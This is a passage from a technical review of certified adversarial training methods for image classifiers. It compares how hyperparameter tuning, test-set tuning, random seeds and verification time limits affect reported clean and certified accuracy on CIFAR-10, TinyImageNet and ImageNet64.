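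Each method had 300 trials per benchmark, divided into three searches of 100. Each search began with ten random settings. A statistical model then predicted clean and certified accuracy for untried settings and picked the one most likely to extend the curve. The search also had minimum accuracies, such as 60% clean and 40% certified at 2/255, to avoid wasting trials on extreme networks. Finally, αβ-CROWN verified the networks on the curve, or a selection when several were nearly identical, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

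The table below compares the original papers, CTBENCH and one network from each new curve. The curves contain other networks with higher clean accuracy.

| Benchmark and method | Original papers | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
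| 2/255, SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| 8/255, IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| 8/255, CROWN-IBP | 46.29% / 33.38% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| 8/255, SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
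| TinyImageNet, IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP | 25.62% / 17.93% | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| TinyImageNet, SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

CROWN-IBP improved the most at 2/255, gaining almost nine points of clean accuracy and almost four of certified accuracy over CTBENCH. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP had 2.48 points higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT with nearly the same clean accuracy, and SABR beat AD-CERT on both measures. Neither MTL-IBP nor SABR used a teacher. CC-Dist still has the highest clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, and AD-CERT still has the highest certified accuracy at 2/255, but leads MTL-IBP by only 0.54 points.

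These comparisons are not quite fair to CC-Dist and AD-CERT, which Kaulen and colleagues did not include. A search of 300 trials might improve both methods too.

The new library does not explain the gains. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks in it with previously published settings, the results were close to the published ones. The settings themselves made the difference:

- IBP and CROWN-IBP did better with some clean loss in the mixture, which later papers had dropped.
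- For CROWN-IBP, keeping a large share of the linear bound until the end of training helped at 2/255. At 8/255, that share had to fall almost to zero.
- For MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, a smaller α and larger training radii were the most important changes.

### How much of the progress is tuning

One way to separate new methods from better tuning is to compare MTL-IBP with IBP when both have had similar treatment. This table gives MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy, in percentage points:

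| Benchmark | Original papers | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 9.07 |

At the small radii, most of the lead remains after tuning, so combining an attack with interval bounds is a real improvement. At 8/255, the lead disappears. MTL-IBP keeps a small advantage in clean accuracy there, but another IBP network on the curve narrows it, with 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy compared with MTL-IBP's 54.18% and 35.27%.

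Many of the reported differences between newer methods came from tuning. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 5.63 points higher than SABR's in the original papers, but only 1.81 points higher in the networks from Kaulen and colleagues. CROWN-IBP, introduced in 2019, trailed MTL-IBP by 9.27 points at ε = 2/255 in the original papers and by 3.60 after the search. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, plain IBP reached 94.00%, slightly above AD-CERT's 93.98%.

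Mao et al. and Kaulen et al. therefore agree that older baselines were undertuned and that certified accuracy hardly differs between methods at 8/255. They disagree about how much clean accuracy is lost by raising certified accuracy at 2/255. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was 1.17 points higher than in its original paper, but its clean accuracy was 1.29 points lower. Kaulen et al. found a network with slightly higher certified accuracy and almost no loss of clean accuracy.

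### Tuning on the test set

For most of these results, the researchers chose hyperparameters on the test images, the flaw already noted for De Palma and colleagues. Some of the chosen settings do well only because they happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues also chose hyperparameters on the test images in their main experiments, to keep their figures comparable with earlier work.

Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on the test set by repeating their CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning instead. At 2/255, every curve was worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 nearly all were. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images. The comparison may overstate the problem somewhat, because holding out images can also leave less data for training.

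A large search can also favour lucky training runs. Kaulen and colleagues trained one network per setting during the search. When they repeated the chosen settings with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, and some settings no longer belonged on the curve. They therefore treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant. By that standard, IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP, CC-Dist and AD-CERT are almost impossible to rank by certified accuracy at 8/255.

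A sound comparison needs held-out images for tuning, several seeds for the final settings and a single use of the test set. Verification takes much of the computing time, but a shorter time limit can easily reduce it. On CIFAR-10, lowering the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut total verification time at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Nearly all the same networks stayed on each trade-off curve, although their certified accuracies were lower. TinyImageNet needed a limit of about 250 seconds. Reducing the number of trials did more harm than shortening the limit, though 50 trials per search often gave a good approximation.

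Fast bounds alone are a less reliable substitute. At 8/255, CROWN ranked the networks on each curve in nearly the same order as branch-and-bound, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 1. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33 across ten networks. Running branch-and-bound on several candidates is therefore worthwhile at small radii, even with a short time limit.

### The gap to empirical robustness

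CC-Dist's teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same size, so we can divide the gap between empirical and certified robustness into two parts. The figures come from De Palma, and those for CC-Dist are averages over six runs.

| Benchmark | CC-Dist, certified | CC-Dist under AutoAttack | Teacher under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.43% | 70.62% | 73.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.05% | 36.40% | 41.62% |
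| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.61% | 32.30% | 34.17% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 14.12% | 18.35% | 25.34% |

The difference between the first two columns is the share of images that AutoAttack could not break and the verifier could not certify. Better verification could certify some of them. The difference between the last two columns is robustness that the student lacks, which only better training could add. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the first difference is 6.19 points and the second is 2.64. At 8/255, they are 1.35 and 5.22 points, so even a perfect verifier would add little.

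The loss of clean accuracy is larger. According to Mao and colleagues, an ordinarily trained CNN7 classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, whereas the ReLU networks with the best certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 classify about 54% correctly. The gaps are very small on MNIST. At ε = 0.1, the best certified accuracy in CTBENCH was 98.52%, and the best adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 98.97% of the images.

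ImageNet64 is the hardest of the standard benchmarks. Certified accuracy there has more than doubled since 2018:

| Method | Year | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2018 | 15.96% | 6.13% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2020 | 16.23% | 8.73% |
| SortNet | 2022 | 14.79% | 9.54% |
| CC-IBP | 2023 | 19.62% | 11.87% |
| Exp-IBP | 2023 | 22.73% | 13.30% |
| CC-IBP, new runs | 2026 | 26.41% | 13.56% |
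| CC-Dist | 2026 | 28.62% | 14.12% |

The first five rows are from De Palma and colleagues, and the last two are from De Palma. Between 2023 and 2026, CC-IBP gained 6.79 points of clean accuracy and 1.69 points of certified accuracy with the same loss function. Adding a teacher raised them by only 2.21 and 0.56 points, so training details again contributed more than the new method. Even the best of these networks misclassifies more than two thirds of the unaltered images, so they are still far from practical at this scale.

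### Choosing a method

At small radii, SABR is a good choice when clean accuracy matters most. In the study by Kaulen and colleagues, its most accurate listed network at 2/255 had 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, about the same as CC-Dist, which needs a teacher. MTL-IBP is the better choice for certified accuracy, especially on TinyImageNet. A teacher may improve either method, but nobody has tested this with equally thorough tuning.

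At 8/255, SortNet is the strongest option if the application does not require a ReLU network. Otherwise, plain IBP with some clean loss in the mixture is a sensible starting point because it needs no attack and certifies as many images as the newer methods. MTL-IBP may then add a point or two of clean accuracy.

The choice can depend on how much time is available for verification. A system that has to certify new inputs while it runs may not have 47 seconds for each, let alone 1,000. Networks trained with IBP or with a large α suit such systems. Kaulen and colleagues want the field to concentrate on certificates that can be computed quickly, rather than keep extending time limits to certify a few more images.

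A full search takes more computing time than many users have. Kaulen and colleagues needed 237 hours on a high-end graphics card to tune MTL-IBP at 2/255, not counting verification. They also tried a simpler search that kept the published MTL-IBP settings and varied only α, over 20 values. Judged by CROWN's bounds, the full search was better at 2/255 but about equally good at 8/255. Starting from published settings and tuning α on held-out images is therefore a reasonable choice when computing time is limited.
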